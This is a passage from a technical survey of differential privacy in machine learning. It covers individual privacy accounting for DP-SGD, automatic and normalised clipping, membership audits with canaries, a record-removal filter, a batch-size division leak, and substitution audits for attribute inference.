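In *Gradients Look Alike*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) object that this guarantee treats the intermediate models as fixed, although they are random. The measured lengths therefore apply only to the observed run, as do the distances Cherubin and colleagues measured.

Yu and colleagues use a definition that applies the usual inequality of differential privacy only to a chosen set of outcomes. Here the set contains only runs that pass through exactly the observed intermediate models. With Gaussian noise, such a run has probability zero whether or not the record is in the data, so the inequality holds even at ε = 0. Rounding to computer precision makes the probability positive but still far smaller than δ = 10⁻⁵, so the inequality still holds for any ε and the guarantee, taken literally, provides no privacy protection.

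The reported ε describes how much an attacker could learn if the trainer had fixed this run's weights in advance and released one noisy gradient at each of them. It is a reasonable summary of one run, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can learn from DP-SGD.

Thudi and colleagues aim for *per-instance differential privacy*, which Wang introduced in 2019. It requires the original inequality to hold for all possible outcomes, but only for one dataset and one added record. This puts a proven limit on how well an attacker can distinguish the dataset with that record from the one without it, although the limit may change if any other record changes.

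### An average over training runs

The usual way to combine privacy losses across steps is to add the largest loss possible at each step, over all the models that training could reach. For DP-SGD on a neural network, the largest possible loss comes from a gradient of length C, so this total is no lower than the standard bound. Feldman and Zrnic (2020) proved in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* that one may instead add the losses within each run and take the maximum over runs. Thudi and colleagues point out that this maximum may be no smaller than the usual total, and that it can't be determined from a finite number of runs.

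Their own composition theorem uses an average. Apart from a small adjustment for earlier steps, the contribution of a step with loss D is

(1/(p(α − 1))) · ln E[e^(p(α − 1)D)],

where E is the average over training runs and p is a number above 1 that the analyst chooses. If D is the same in every run, the formula returns D. If D varies, the exponential gives more weight to the runs with high losses, and as p grows the result approaches the maximum.

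A small p makes the formula closer to an ordinary average but raises the order α for earlier steps. At p = 2, the order roughly doubles with every step further back, which makes the bound useless after a few dozen steps. Thudi and colleagues therefore set p to three times the number of steps. With this choice, an order of 8 at the last step corresponds to an order of almost 11 at the first.

This choice makes the average very sensitive to rare runs. The main experiments use α = 8 and an accounted ε of 10, so the total worst-case loss at this order is more than 8. At the worst-case loss per step, the exponent p(α − 1)D is therefore at least 3 × 7 × 8 = 168. Suppose a record reaches the worst-case loss at some step in one run out of ten and has zero loss in the other nine. An ordinary average would be 10% of the worst case, but the theorem gives 98.6%. If only one run in a million reached the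 worst case, the theorem would still give 92%.

Thudi and colleagues used ten runs, which would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million event. They argue that a constant number of runs is enough, but their formula for that number has an exponent with the wrong sign. Solving the inequality in their proof gives at least tens of billions of runs at these settings. The theorem is unaffected, but the published values are estimates that hold only if losses vary little between runs. The ten runs agreed closely for most records, which is some evidence that losses do vary little.

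#### Which records gained

Thudi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 10 passes and a 20-layer one on CIFAR-10 for 200, with C = 1 and an average batch of 128. For MNIST, they added 100 test images to the training set one at a time and used ten models to estimate each step's contribution to the privacy loss. For CIFAR-10, they computed the privacy loss in a single step for 500 images at the start, middle and end of training.

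At the start of training, most records had the worst-case privacy loss, and for the first few steps the new bound was higher than the standard one because of the raised order. Privacy losses later fell steeply, and for some records the guarantee improved more than tenfold. It improved more for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, and this difference was largest at the end of training. Because the total loss is the sum over all steps, a record that stays at the worst case for the first tenth of training has a total loss of at least a tenth of the standard one.

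For MNIST records near the 10th percentile of sensitivity, training with less noise, at an accounted ε of 10 rather than 1, produced disproportionately low privacy losses. This is probably because a model trained with less noise learns these records sooner, which shortens their gradients.

### When similar gradients help

*Gradients Look Alike* starts from the idea that a record is hard to detect if many others produce almost the same gradient. Thudi and colleagues define a record's *sensitivity distribution* as the distribution of how far adding the record moves the update. This distance varies because the rest of the batch is random.

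In ordinary DP-SGD the update is a sum, so adding a record whose clipped gradient is g moves it by g, whatever else is in the batch. The record's sensitivity is the length of g, and the per-step bound is the same even if every other record has an identical gradient. The gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10 therefore come from short gradients, not from similar ones. Similar records can still help indirectly, because a model learns common kinds of images sooner and their gradients then shrink.

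When the update is the mean of the batch's gradients, the effect of adding a record depends directly on how close its gradient is to that mean. If b records have mean gradient m, adding one with gradient g moves the mean by ‖g − m‖/(b + 1). For example, if 127 records all have the same gradient of length C, adding another with that gradient moves the sum by C but leaves the mean unchanged.

But the mean has a much higher worst-case sensitivity than the sum divided by the expected batch size of 128. Adding a second record to a batch of one can move the mean by as much as C, while it moves the scaled sum by at most C/128. A private mean would need 128 times as much noise, which is why Thudi and colleagues call it impractical. Their per-step bound for the mean was less than a tenth of the worst case in the middle and at the end of training. It fell further as batches grew, because the means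 of large batches are more alike.

### From records to attributes

A record's individual ε gives little information about how sensitive DP-SGD is to a change in one of the record's attributes. If the clipped gradient has length a with the recorded value and b with another value, changing the value moves the gradient by at most a + b. The lengths alone don't determine how far it actually moves. In the logistic regression example, changing the label moved the gradient by the maximum amount, but changing the smoking value moved it by less than a fifth of the maximum.

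A low individual ε can be especially misleading about the label. Take a healthy patient with nine attributes equal to 1, for whom the model predicts a 1% probability of disease. The gradient's length is only 0.03, so adding or removing this record has almost no effect. If the label were "diseased", the gradient would point the other way with length 2.97, which clipping would shorten to 1. Changing the label therefore moves the clipped gradient by 1.03. In a full-batch step, the average privacy loss for the label is more than 1,000 times that for membership. The same problem affects correctly classified images, whose gradients are short only because the recorded label matches the model's prediction.

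Thudi and colleagues' bound for the mean update (Theorem 3.6) compares two arbitrary datasets, so it could apply to two that differ in one attribute, though no published work appears to have used it this way. It would work poorly for the summed update because the proof compares every possible batch from one dataset with every possible batch from the other, so the bound includes ordinary differences between batches. The bound is above zero even for two identical datasets, unless all batches give the same sum. In the experiments with the summed update, it was much worse than the standard bound.

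Their composition theorem is more promising for attributes because it also holds for any two datasets. Cherubin and colleagues measured how far an attribute moved the gradient in a single run, and the theorem could combine such measurements from many runs into one bound. That bound would have the same sensitivity to rare runs.

The closest published work, *How Do Input Attributes Impact the Privacy Loss in Differential Privacy?* (Mueller, Kolek and colleagues, 2022), starts from the gradient's length. It divides a record's individual privacy loss among its input attributes to find the sensitive ones. Like the partial sensitivity of Müller and colleagues, this method doesn't measure how well an attacker could tell two values of one attribute apart.

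### Individual privacy filters

Individual privacy losses can support a guarantee for every dataset if the trainer acts on them during training. Feldman and Zrnic do this with a *Rényi filter*, which gives every record the same privacy budget. Before each step, the trainer uses the length of each record's gradient to compute the privacy loss that the record would incur, and permanently excludes any record whose total would exceed the budget. No record can then exceed the budget in any run, so the maximum loss over runs is known in advance.

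Whether a record is excluded depends only on that record and on weights that the accounting already treats as public. Removing one person therefore doesn't directly change who else takes part. *S-BDT* (2023) uses such a filter to train decision trees, and can continue for any number of rounds with the records that still have budget left. As Yu and colleagues note, the formal guarantee remains the same for all records. The benefit is extra training on records with short gradients. Misclassified records tend to have long gradients, so they use up their budgets first.

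The same argument seems to work for an attribute. In full-batch training, the trainer could compute the largest distance between a record's clipped gradients for any two values of the attribute, and calculate the record's privacy loss from this distance instead of its gradient length. The distance is the same whichever value the record holds, so excluding the record wouldn't reveal the value. If a purchase moved the clipped gradient by 0.2C, the customer's record could take part in 100 times as many steps as the clipping bound of 2C allows. The guarantee would cover every dataset, but the trainer would have to compute a gradient for every possible value at each step. No published method appears to do this.

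### Normalised clipping

All these savings depend on leaving short gradients short. Bu and colleagues propose a popular alternative, *automatic clipping*, that lengthens them. It replaces each gradient g with

g / (‖g‖ + γ),

where γ is a small constant, 0.01 by default. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*, write the same constant as r. The new length is always below 1, so the worst-case guarantee is the same as for ordinary clipping with C = 1.

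Automatic clipping is appealing because the trainer no longer has to choose C. In one ImageNet experiment that Bu and colleagues reproduced, doubling C reduced accuracy from 45% to 31%, and quadrupling it reduced accuracy to 0.1%. On the image tasks they tested, automatic clipping was as accurate as ordinary clipping or slightly more accurate. For example, with a pre-trained network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, it reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for ordinary clipping.

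The lengthening is a disadvantage for individual privacy. The formula multiplies a gradient near zero by almost 1/γ, or 100. The table shows the effect on gradients of different lengths. Its last column is for DP-PSAC, a method by Xia and co-workers that Meng and colleagues describe. When C = 1, DP-PSAC divides g by ‖g‖ + r/(‖g‖ + r), where r is also 0.01.

| Original length | Ordinary clipping, C = 1 | Automatic clipping | DP-PSAC |
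|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.0011 |

With automatic clipping, a gradient's clipped length falls to a tenth of the maximum only when the original gradient is about 1,000 times shorter than that maximum. Bu and colleagues present this as an advantage, because almost every record then contributes as much signal as the noise permits. The extra signal also makes the record easier to detect. DP-PSAC leaves the shortest gradients almost unchanged, so it preserves more of the privacy saving.

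Automatic clipping can also increase the distance between two nearby gradients, which ordinary clipping never does. Suppose our healthy patient has a score of −4.6, and smoking would raise it to −4.1. The gradients for the two versions of the record are 0.025 apart, and ordinary clipping with C = 1 doesn't change that distance. Automatic clipping increases it to 0.27. In a full-batch step with the same noise, the average privacy loss for smoking is then more than 100 times larger than with ordinary clipping, while the accounted ε is the same.

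### What a trainer can do with individual figures

Like the Bayes security score for an attribute, an individual ε can leak private data if the trainer publishes it. Yu and colleagues suggest giving each person only their own value, which causes no additional privacy loss for anyone else. They also show that a trainer can release noisy averages and percentiles with an average error of about 1%, which adds 0.1 to ε. Using individual values to change the training is riskier. Thudi and colleagues warn that if the trainer drops the most exposed records and trains again, the choice of records depends on the data and needs its own privacy analysis.

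Recent work has applied individual privacy losses mainly to unlearning, the removal of a record's influence from a finished model without retraining from scratch. In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) estimate each record's privacy loss from its gradient lengths during training. In their analysis, the number of further training steps needed to forget a record grows only with the logarithm of this loss. In experiments without added noise, the estimates also predicted which records were hard to forget.

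A formal certificate is harder to obtain. In *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) calculate the noise needed to delete each record and find that it varies by about a factor of ten. They can compute a record's sensitivities exactly if training is deterministic and the loss is smooth and convex. Noisy training makes the gradients random, and they then obtain bounds only for ridge regression, a simple linear model, and only with high probability. They know of no way to derive such certificates when the batches are random, as in DP-SGD.

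Other methods set different levels of protection in advance. *INO-SGD* (2026) describes individualised privacy, in which each person has a chosen privacy budget that the trainer can enforce with a separate clipping norm for that person's gradients. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used membership attacks to find that the groups contributing the largest gradients are the most exposed, then lowered the clipping norm for those groups. On MNIST this narrowed the gap in risk between groups, but accuracy fell from 94.5% to 92.6%.

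Outliers benefit least from individual accounting because their gradients tend to stay large and their privacy bounds remain close to the worst case. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) distinguishes analyses that measure such differences afterwards from methods that act on them. Its own method gives high-risk records less influence on the synthetic data, so the people who stand out most get stronger protection than the rest.

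## Membership audits: how close measured leakage comes to the accounted bound

Individual privacy accounting tightens the upper bound on leakage for records with short gradients. Audits give a lower bound, and the first audits found far less leakage than the accounted ε allows.

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, trained logistic regression models and neural networks on two datasets and attacked them with membership and attribute inference. They found a "huge gap" between the guaranteed limit on leakage and the leakage the attacks could measure. The noise needed for a strong guarantee made the models useless, and accurate models required so little noise that the guarantee was essentially meaningless. Even on those accurate models, the attacks measured relatively little leakage.

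They also compared several accounting methods. A tighter method doesn't change what a given run leaks, because the noise is the same. But if the trainer fixes ε and asks the accountant how much noise it requires, a tighter method permits less noise, and the model leaks more at the same ε. Part of any gap can therefore come from the accounting. There are at least five possible causes:

- The attack is weak.
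- The auditor trained too few models to prove a high ε.
- The attacker sees less than the accounting assumes.
- The target's gradients are shorter than C.
- The accounting overestimates leakage even for the strongest attacker.

A low figure that comes from a weak attack or too few models is no evidence of privacy.

### Stronger attacks

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, showed that measured leakage depended heavily on the attack. They replaced a few training records with copies of a planted one and tested whether they could detect the change from the trained model. The usual attack stamped a pattern in the corner of an image and changed its label. On Fashion-MNIST, it established a lower bound on ε of no more than 0.11, even when they clipped the gradients and added no noise, which made the accounted ε infinite. The bound was low because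 the attack relied on very long gradients, which clipping shortened.

Their own attack uses the direction in which the training images vary least. Training changes the model little in that direction, so even a clipped gradient has a detectable effect. The planted image lies along this direction and carries the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which makes its gradient large. For some common settings on standard datasets, the audited ε was about ten times higher than with earlier methods and within a factor of about ten of the accounted ε. The training procedure was the same for both the old and new attacks, so the improvement came from the attack itself.

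This result also limits how much better proofs can reduce ε. Earlier advances in accounting had reduced it by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with the simplest analysis. Because the lower bound is only a factor of ten below the accounted ε, later proofs could reduce ε by at most a factor of ten for the same settings.

The number of runs still limits how large an ε an audit can prove. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that 500 runs on each dataset, even without errors, can show only that ε is at least 4.54 at 99% confidence. By the same formula, showing that ε is at least 10 would take about 117,000 errorless runs on each dataset.

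### Planted gradients

An *input-space canary* is an image or other record that the auditor adds to the training data. The auditor controls its gradient only indirectly, and the gradient may shrink as the model learns. With a *gradient-space canary*, the auditor inserts a gradient directly, with length C at every step, as standard accounting allows.

Nasr and colleagues found in their 2021 paper *Adversary Instantiation* that the audited ε rose with the attacker's power, and that the strongest attacker reached the accounted bound. The proof therefore can't be overestimating leakage for that attacker.

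*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gave tight estimates for ordinary datasets, not only for artificial ones designed to make the attack easy. Its method also needed far fewer training runs than the thousands required before.

An audit can draw much stronger conclusions from the same error rates if it assumes a shape for the noise. If the attacker's observations follow two bell curves of equal width, a single pair of error rates determines the distance between them, which in turn determines ε. For example, at δ = 10⁻⁵, error rates of 5% and 30% prove an ε of only 2.6 without this assumption but imply an ε of about 11 with it. The larger value is reliable only if the assumption holds.

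### Auditing in one run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) how to audit with a single training run instead of thousands of runs that each test one canary. The auditor prepares thousands of canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which ones were included and may skip the doubtful cases.

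Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use each canary's full score, which holds more information than a yes-or-no guess. They trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 steps with 5,000 gradient-space canaries. The canaries lowered the network's accuracy of about 70% by roughly one percentage point. Each canary's gradient is C in one coordinate and zero elsewhere. Its score is the sum of the noisy gradients in that coordinate over all steps, divided by √T. A canary included in training adds C to that sum each time it enters the batch, while the score of one left out contains only noise. The auditor fits a bell curve to each group's scores, then calculates ε from the two curves, allowing for uncertainty in the fit.

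Across the privacy levels tested, this method recovered 63% to 84% of the accounted ε. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with the 2023 method and with a refinement by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri. They also planted three errors in the DP-SGD code. The claimed ε is 8 in every row of the table.

| DP-SGD code | True ε | 2023 method | Refined method | Bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
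| Noise set for C/2, gradients clipped at C | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the accounted sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

An audited ε above 8 reveals an error. The bell-curve method detects all three errors, the refined method two and the 2023 method none. For the correct code, the difference between 3.33 and 6.65 comes only from the statistical method, because the training procedure, canaries and attacker's access are the same. With 100 canaries, the bell-curve method proved more leakage than the others did with nearly 2,500.

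Its confidence level holds only if the scores follow bell curves, an assumption the 2023 method doesn't make. Agrawal and colleagues checked the fit and estimated that the approximation error is far smaller than δ. The planted errors did not change the curves' shape, but another kind of error might.

The same model can isolate the effect of short gradients. For the paper's settings of q = 0.082 and σ = 2.62, the centres of the two curves are 1.56 standard deviations apart, which gives an ε of about 7.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the canary's gradient had length C/2 at every step, ε would be about 3.3, and at C/10 about 0.55. These values are for an attacker who sees every update and knows both curves exactly. Real gradients on MNIST often become very short during training, so the audited ε for an ordinary digit can be low even when the attack is strong and the accounting is correct.

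### Attackers who see only the finished model

A hospital that publishes only its finished model might expect less leakage, because the noise from later steps partly hides the effects of earlier ones. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, found that this protection can be small. Standard accounting holds for any initial parameters, so they chose the initial parameters to make the attack as easy as possible. At an accounted ε of 10, their audits gave these results:

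| Training data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of 1,000 records | 7.21 | 6.95 |
| Full dataset | 6.48 | 4.96 |

Initial parameters can matter because they affect the other records' gradients. If the model already fits the ordinary images when training starts, those images have short gradients and a planted image stands out. Conversely, as Modi and colleagues point out, Jagielski and colleagues observed lower audited values with random initial parameters. An attacker can't normally choose a hospital's initial parameters, but might be able to if the hospital starts from a model someone else published.

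Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2025) used gradient-space canaries with an attacker who sees the final model but not the intermediate updates. As Modi and colleagues describe the method, the auditor first trains a separate model to find the parameter that changes most. The auditor then uses a canary whose gradient acts only on that parameter, and compares the parameter's values before and after training. Modi and colleagues report that such audits have come within about 30% of the accounted ε. Hiding the intermediate updates therefore provides little protection when a canary pushes the same parameter at every step.

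#### One set of models, several audited values

Some of this closeness depends on statistical shortcuts. Modi and colleagues audited a network trained on MNIST at an accounted ε of 10, using a blank image as the canary. They trained 200 models with it and 200 without. The attacker classifies a model by its loss on the blank image, using a threshold that the auditor must choose.

The main leakage estimate, 3.71, relies on two shortcuts. The auditor assumes normal distributions and chooses the threshold on the same models used to measure its success. Without the normality assumption, the same 400 models give 1.07. If the auditor also uses separate models to choose the threshold, the result is between 0.07 and 0.67, depending on how the models are divided. With 1,000 models, the main estimate rises only to 4.01, while the most cautious method gives between 0.13 and 1.16.

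The earlier near-tight audits, including those by Annamalai and De Cristofaro and by Cebere and co-workers, also used these shortcuts. Modi and colleagues quote *Tight Auditing*, which acknowledges that choosing a threshold in this way is "technically not valid". They also prove that the bell-curve assumption can fail when batches are random or the attacker sees only the final result. The true ε could still be close to 10, but these 400 models alone aren't enough to prove it.

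### A filter that removes suspicious records

Modi and colleagues then propose a way to lower the audited ε while keeping the accounted ε the same. During each pass through the data, the trainer scores every record in a batch, usually by the size of the largest coordinate in its gradient. After the pass, the trainer sets the gradients of the highest-scoring records in each class to zero for the rest of training. In the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, five records per class drop out after each pass, so 100 passes exclude 8.3% of the MNIST training data and 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data.

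#### The privacy proof

Unlike the Rényi filter, this one ranks records against each other, so one person's record can affect whether others stay. Each record's score still depends only on that record and the released models. Suppose one dataset has scores 9, 7, 4 and 2, and its neighbour has an extra record with a score of 8. Removing the two highest scores leaves 4 and 2 in the first dataset, and 7, 4 and 2 in the second. The extra record is removed in place of the record with a score of 7, so the datasets still differ by one record. The next DP-SGD step therefore has the same privacy bound as before.

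The pseudocode of Modi and colleagues doesn't quite match their proof. The proof assumes that a record's removal depends only on the data and the released models. In the pseudocode, a record keeps the score from the last batch that included it, so its removal also depends on the secret choice of batches. Scoring all records with the current model before each removal would fix the mismatch.

The filter can make a change in one attribute more visible. Suppose a patient's score is just above the cutoff if he smokes and just below it if he doesn't. Changing the smoking attribute then removes his record and keeps another patient's in its place. From then on, the gradient sums with and without the change differ by the distance between the two patients' gradients, which can be as much as 2C even if smoking itself moves the gradient by only 0.35C. The clipping bound covers this case, but a smaller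 bound derived for the attribute alone would not.

#### Results

The table gives the audited ε for four kinds of canary at an accounted ε of 10, with a final-model attacker. The auditor makes the adversarial image by altering an image slightly until the model misclassifies it.

| Canary | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 3.71 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
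| Image along the direction of least variation | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Adversarial image | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Image with a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |

The largest loss of accuracy was on shopping data at an accounted ε of 10, from 87.7% to 83.1%. The zeros are only approximate. In another experiment with a blank image on MNIST, the audited ε was 2.45 without the filter and 0.59 with it.

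Modi and colleagues also tried to design an image that would escape the filter. The most successful version stayed in training for about 17 of the 100 passes on average, compared with 6 for the original. But it was harder to detect even without the filter, where its audited ε was 1.96, compared with 2.45 for the original. With the filter, its audited ε was zero.

Gradient-space canaries defeated the filter. One attack planted 500 identical gradients just below the removal threshold, and the audited ε was 27.26 with or without the filter. Another planted 500 gradients in one direction and 600 slightly shorter ones in the opposite direction, so that they summed to zero. The filter removed the longer gradients, which left the shorter ones uncancelled and raised the audited ε from 4.43 to 27.26. These figures concern hundreds of records at once, so they don't contradict an accounted ε of 10 for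 a single record. An ε of 27.26 is also the highest value that 200 runs on each side can give under the standard formula for two normal distributions, so the attacks that reached it made no errors.

#### Real privacy or a blind spot

Modi and colleagues leave open whether the filtered procedure leaks less than its accounted ε or current input-space audits fail to detect the leakage.

When the filter removes a canary early, the protection is at least partly real, because a record that drops out after six passes has no direct influence on the remaining 94. A patient whose gradients are long, but not long enough for removal, doesn't get this protection. When Modi and colleagues audited every ordinary MNIST training image after filtering, even the most exposed one leaked much less than the canary had without the filter. This is evidence against a large hidden leak, but only for an attack based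 on the finished model's loss.

The tests also left out a strong known attack, because all runs started from ordinary random parameters rather than parameters chosen to help the attacker. Annamalai and De Cristofaro had reached 4.96 with chosen parameters on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, whereas the blank image in the table reached only 0.46 even without the filter. The two papers may have used different networks and training settings, so the initial parameters may not explain the whole difference. Still, an audit that finds so little leakage in ordinary DP-SGD is a weak test of an improvement to it. The MNIST results are more informative because the unfiltered audits found substantial leakage there.

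The filter also disadvantages people whose data is unlike the rest. Modi and colleagues tested it on images of coloured digits, where each class had a common colour and a rare one. When 0.5% of each class had the rare colour, the filter removed all of those images. When 25% did, it removed 3% to 4% of them, compared with about 1% of the others. In a hospital, the filter might protect patients with rare conditions by removing their records from training, which would make the model less accurate for patients like them.

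### Dividing by the batch size

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui et al., 2026) describes the opposite gap, in which measured leakage exceeds the stated guarantee. Standard proofs analyse the noisy sum of gradients and leave out the division by the expected batch size, Nq, where N is the number of records and q is the sampling rate. The omission is safe if the divisor is the same for both datasets, but under add/remove adjacency the divisor is Nq for one and (N + 1)q for the other.

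The noise then differs as well. With four records, its standard deviation after division is σC/(4q), and with five it is σC/(5q), which is 20% smaller. An attacker can't reliably detect this difference from one coordinate, but an update contains a separate noise value for every parameter. From 100 values, the attacker can estimate the standard deviation to within about 7%, and from 20,000 values to within 0.5%. Larger models therefore leak more, although the standard guarantee doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

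Wang and colleagues audited single training steps of four published methods on datasets of four and five images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks had from about 20,000 to more than a million parameters. For each possible dataset, the attacker subtracts the expected gradient, rescales the remainder and tests whether it looks like standard normal noise. Over 10,000 trials, all four methods leaked more than their stated guarantee allowed. One of them divides by the actual batch size instead of the expected size, which causes a similar problem whenever the extra record enters the batch.

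The experiments use tiny datasets and a high noise multiplier, σ = 10, because these make the error easiest to detect. The paper also calculates weaker guarantees for the full MNIST dataset, but a weaker guarantee doesn't prove that an attack exists. The noise alone allows a rough estimate of whether an attacker could detect an added record. With 60,000 records and 1.5 million parameters, adding one record changes the noise by one part in 60,000. This is only 0.03 times the error in the attacker's estimate for a single step, but about three times the error over 10,000 observed steps, which is enough to detect.

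Version 1.5 of the Opacus library divides by Nq rounded down to a whole number. The standard guarantee is valid when both datasets give the same divisor, which they usually do. But with q = 0.005, the divisor is 299 for 59,999 records and 300 for 60,000. The noise then differs by 0.33%, almost six times the estimation error for a model with 1.5 million parameters, so one step could reveal which dataset the trainer used. One such pair of neighbouring datasets invalidates the guarantee. A divisor that doesn't depend on the private data avoids the problem.

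This leak reveals the number of records, not their contents. Changing one attribute doesn't change the number of records or the batch size, so the error doesn't affect attribute inference.

### Interpreting a low audited ε

An attack can succeed even when the audited ε is zero. Suppose an attack detects the canary in 11 of 200 runs that include it and raises one false alarm in 200 runs without it. The observed rates give an estimated ε of 2.4, but after allowing for chance, the proven lower bound is zero. Modi and colleagues calculate that this can happen even with thousands of runs if the counts are equally small.

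A hospital can learn more from a low measured value by repeating the audit with a planted gradient of length C. If the audit detects that gradient but not a planted patient record, it has enough statistical power to find leakage of that size, so the record's low value must come from its gradients or from the difficulty of recognising their effect in the finished model. The low value applies to that kind of record and attacker, and it supports keeping the intermediate updates secret. It doesn't justify a lower accounted ε, which has to cover records and attacks that the auditor never tried.

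A patient's attributes can be exposed even when a membership audit measures little leakage. For example, an audit could find almost no leakage for a healthy patient whose gradient is short because the model already predicts his label well, but an attacker who knows he is in the data could still infer his diagnosis.

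## Substitution audits: what changes when the attacker guesses a label or another record

Most audits of private machine learning test membership. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), attribute inference appears only in special cases such as label privacy and synthetic data. To test whether an attacker can infer a patient's diagnosis, an audit has to compare two training runs that include the patient with different diagnoses.

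Pradhan and colleagues designed substitution audits to show that measured leakage can exceed what an ε computed under add/remove adjacency allows. That ε accounts for a change of at most C in the summed gradient, but two versions of a record can have clipped gradients 2C apart. Add/remove adjacency is still common in audits. Modi and colleagues, for example, use it because it permits the tightest analysis of DP-SGD with independent sampling.

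### From add/remove to substitution

Any add/remove guarantee implies a weaker one for substitution. Let D contain the patient's original record, D′ the altered record, and D₀ neither. Both D and D′ are add/remove neighbours of D₀, so for any set S of outputs

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ) + δ.

Multiplying out gives 2ε in place of ε and (1 + e^ε)δ in place of δ. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* gives the same conversion. At ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the new δ is about 56 times as large, or 0.00056. If δ should be smaller than one divided by the number of records, this is too high for a hospital with 2,000 patients, where the limit would be 0.0005.

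This conversion works for every private algorithm, so it has to assume that the outputs that best separate D from D₀ also best separate D₀ from D′. A DP-SGD accountant can avoid this assumption by comparing D and D′ directly. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* proves that, when each record enters the batch independently, the worst case is that all other records have zero gradients and the target's gradient is C in one dataset and −C in the other. Anyone who has the output for this artificial dataset could draw a random batch of real patients and add their gradients to it, and the result would have the same distribution as the output for the real dataset. Since processing an output can't make two datasets easier to tell apart, the real dataset can't leak more than the artificial one.

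For full-batch training, the three calculations are simple enough to compare by hand. With 500 steps, σ = 22.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ they give:

| Accounting | ε |
|---|---|
| Add/remove | 4.4 |
| Substitution, computed directly | 10.0 |
| Substitution, converted from add/remove | 11.0 |

The direct value is more than twice the add/remove value because δ is the same in every row. Pradhan and colleagues find that the ratio exceeds 2 mainly at high sampling rates and low noise.

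The privacy accounting also has to match how the trainer forms batches. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, *Avoiding Pitfalls* reports an add/remove ε of 0.80 for independent sampling and 12.98 for random batches of a fixed size. In a fixed-size batch, an added record takes another's place, so the sum of clipped gradients can change by as much as 2C even under add/remove adjacency. Replacing a record can produce the same two output distributions, so the substitution ε for fixed-size batches is at least 12.98.

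### What an add/remove guarantee still limits

An add/remove guarantee limits attribute inference if the hospital reads it correctly. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* bounds the attacker's success rate by 1 − f(b), where f is the privacy curve and b is the attacker's success rate without the model. The bound holds for f computed under either adjacency.

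The 500-step example is equivalent to one full-batch step with σ = 1, so the add/remove curve again limits an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly to a success rate of 84%. The best attack reaches this limit if the two gradients are 2C apart at every step. Using the substitution curve in the same formula gives a valid but much looser limit of 98%.

The hospital would be wrong to use the membership limit, which is 69% in this example, or to read the ε of 4.4 as a limit on how well anyone can distinguish two versions of a record. Pradhan and colleagues are concerned with the second reading, the usual way to interpret an ε.

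### Five pairs of canaries

A substitution audit needs two canaries, one for each dataset. Pradhan and colleagues construct five kinds of pair:

| Canary | Difference between the two datasets | What the attacker uses |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted dataset | One gradient is C or −C, and all others are zero | Sum of the noisy gradients |
| Crafted gradient | One planted gradient is C or −C in a single parameter, and the other records are real | Change in that parameter over training |
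| Crafted input | One record has different inputs and the same label | The finished model's scores for the two records |
| Mislabelled record | One record has a different label and the same inputs | The finished model's scores for the two records |
| Natural record | A real record replaces another real record | The finished model's scores for the two records |

The crafted dataset reproduces the worst case in the accounting. If the canary enters k batches, the sum of the gradients follows a normal distribution centred on kC or −kC, depending on the dataset. The attacker doesn't know k, so they average over its possible values to compare how likely the observed sum is under each dataset.

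The crafted gradient is adapted from the membership audit by Cebere and co-workers. The auditor does a trial run and picks the parameter that changes least. The canary's effect is probably easier to see in a parameter that otherwise hardly changes.

The last three canaries start from a real target record, the one that a model trained without privacy is least confident about. The auditor looks for a partner whose gradient points as far as possible in the opposite direction. For the crafted input, an optimiser starts from a blank image and adjusts its pixels until the gradient is similar in size to the target's and has a low cosine similarity with it. For the mislabelled record, the auditor tries every label, and for the natural record, searches through real examples that the trainer did not use.

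### From error rates to ε

To convert the attacker's error rates into an audited ε, Pradhan and colleagues use *Gaussian differential privacy*, which makes the same assumption of two equally wide bell curves as earlier membership audits. The upper confidence limits for the two error rates determine μ, the distance between the curves in standard deviations:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR).

The audited ε is the value that solves

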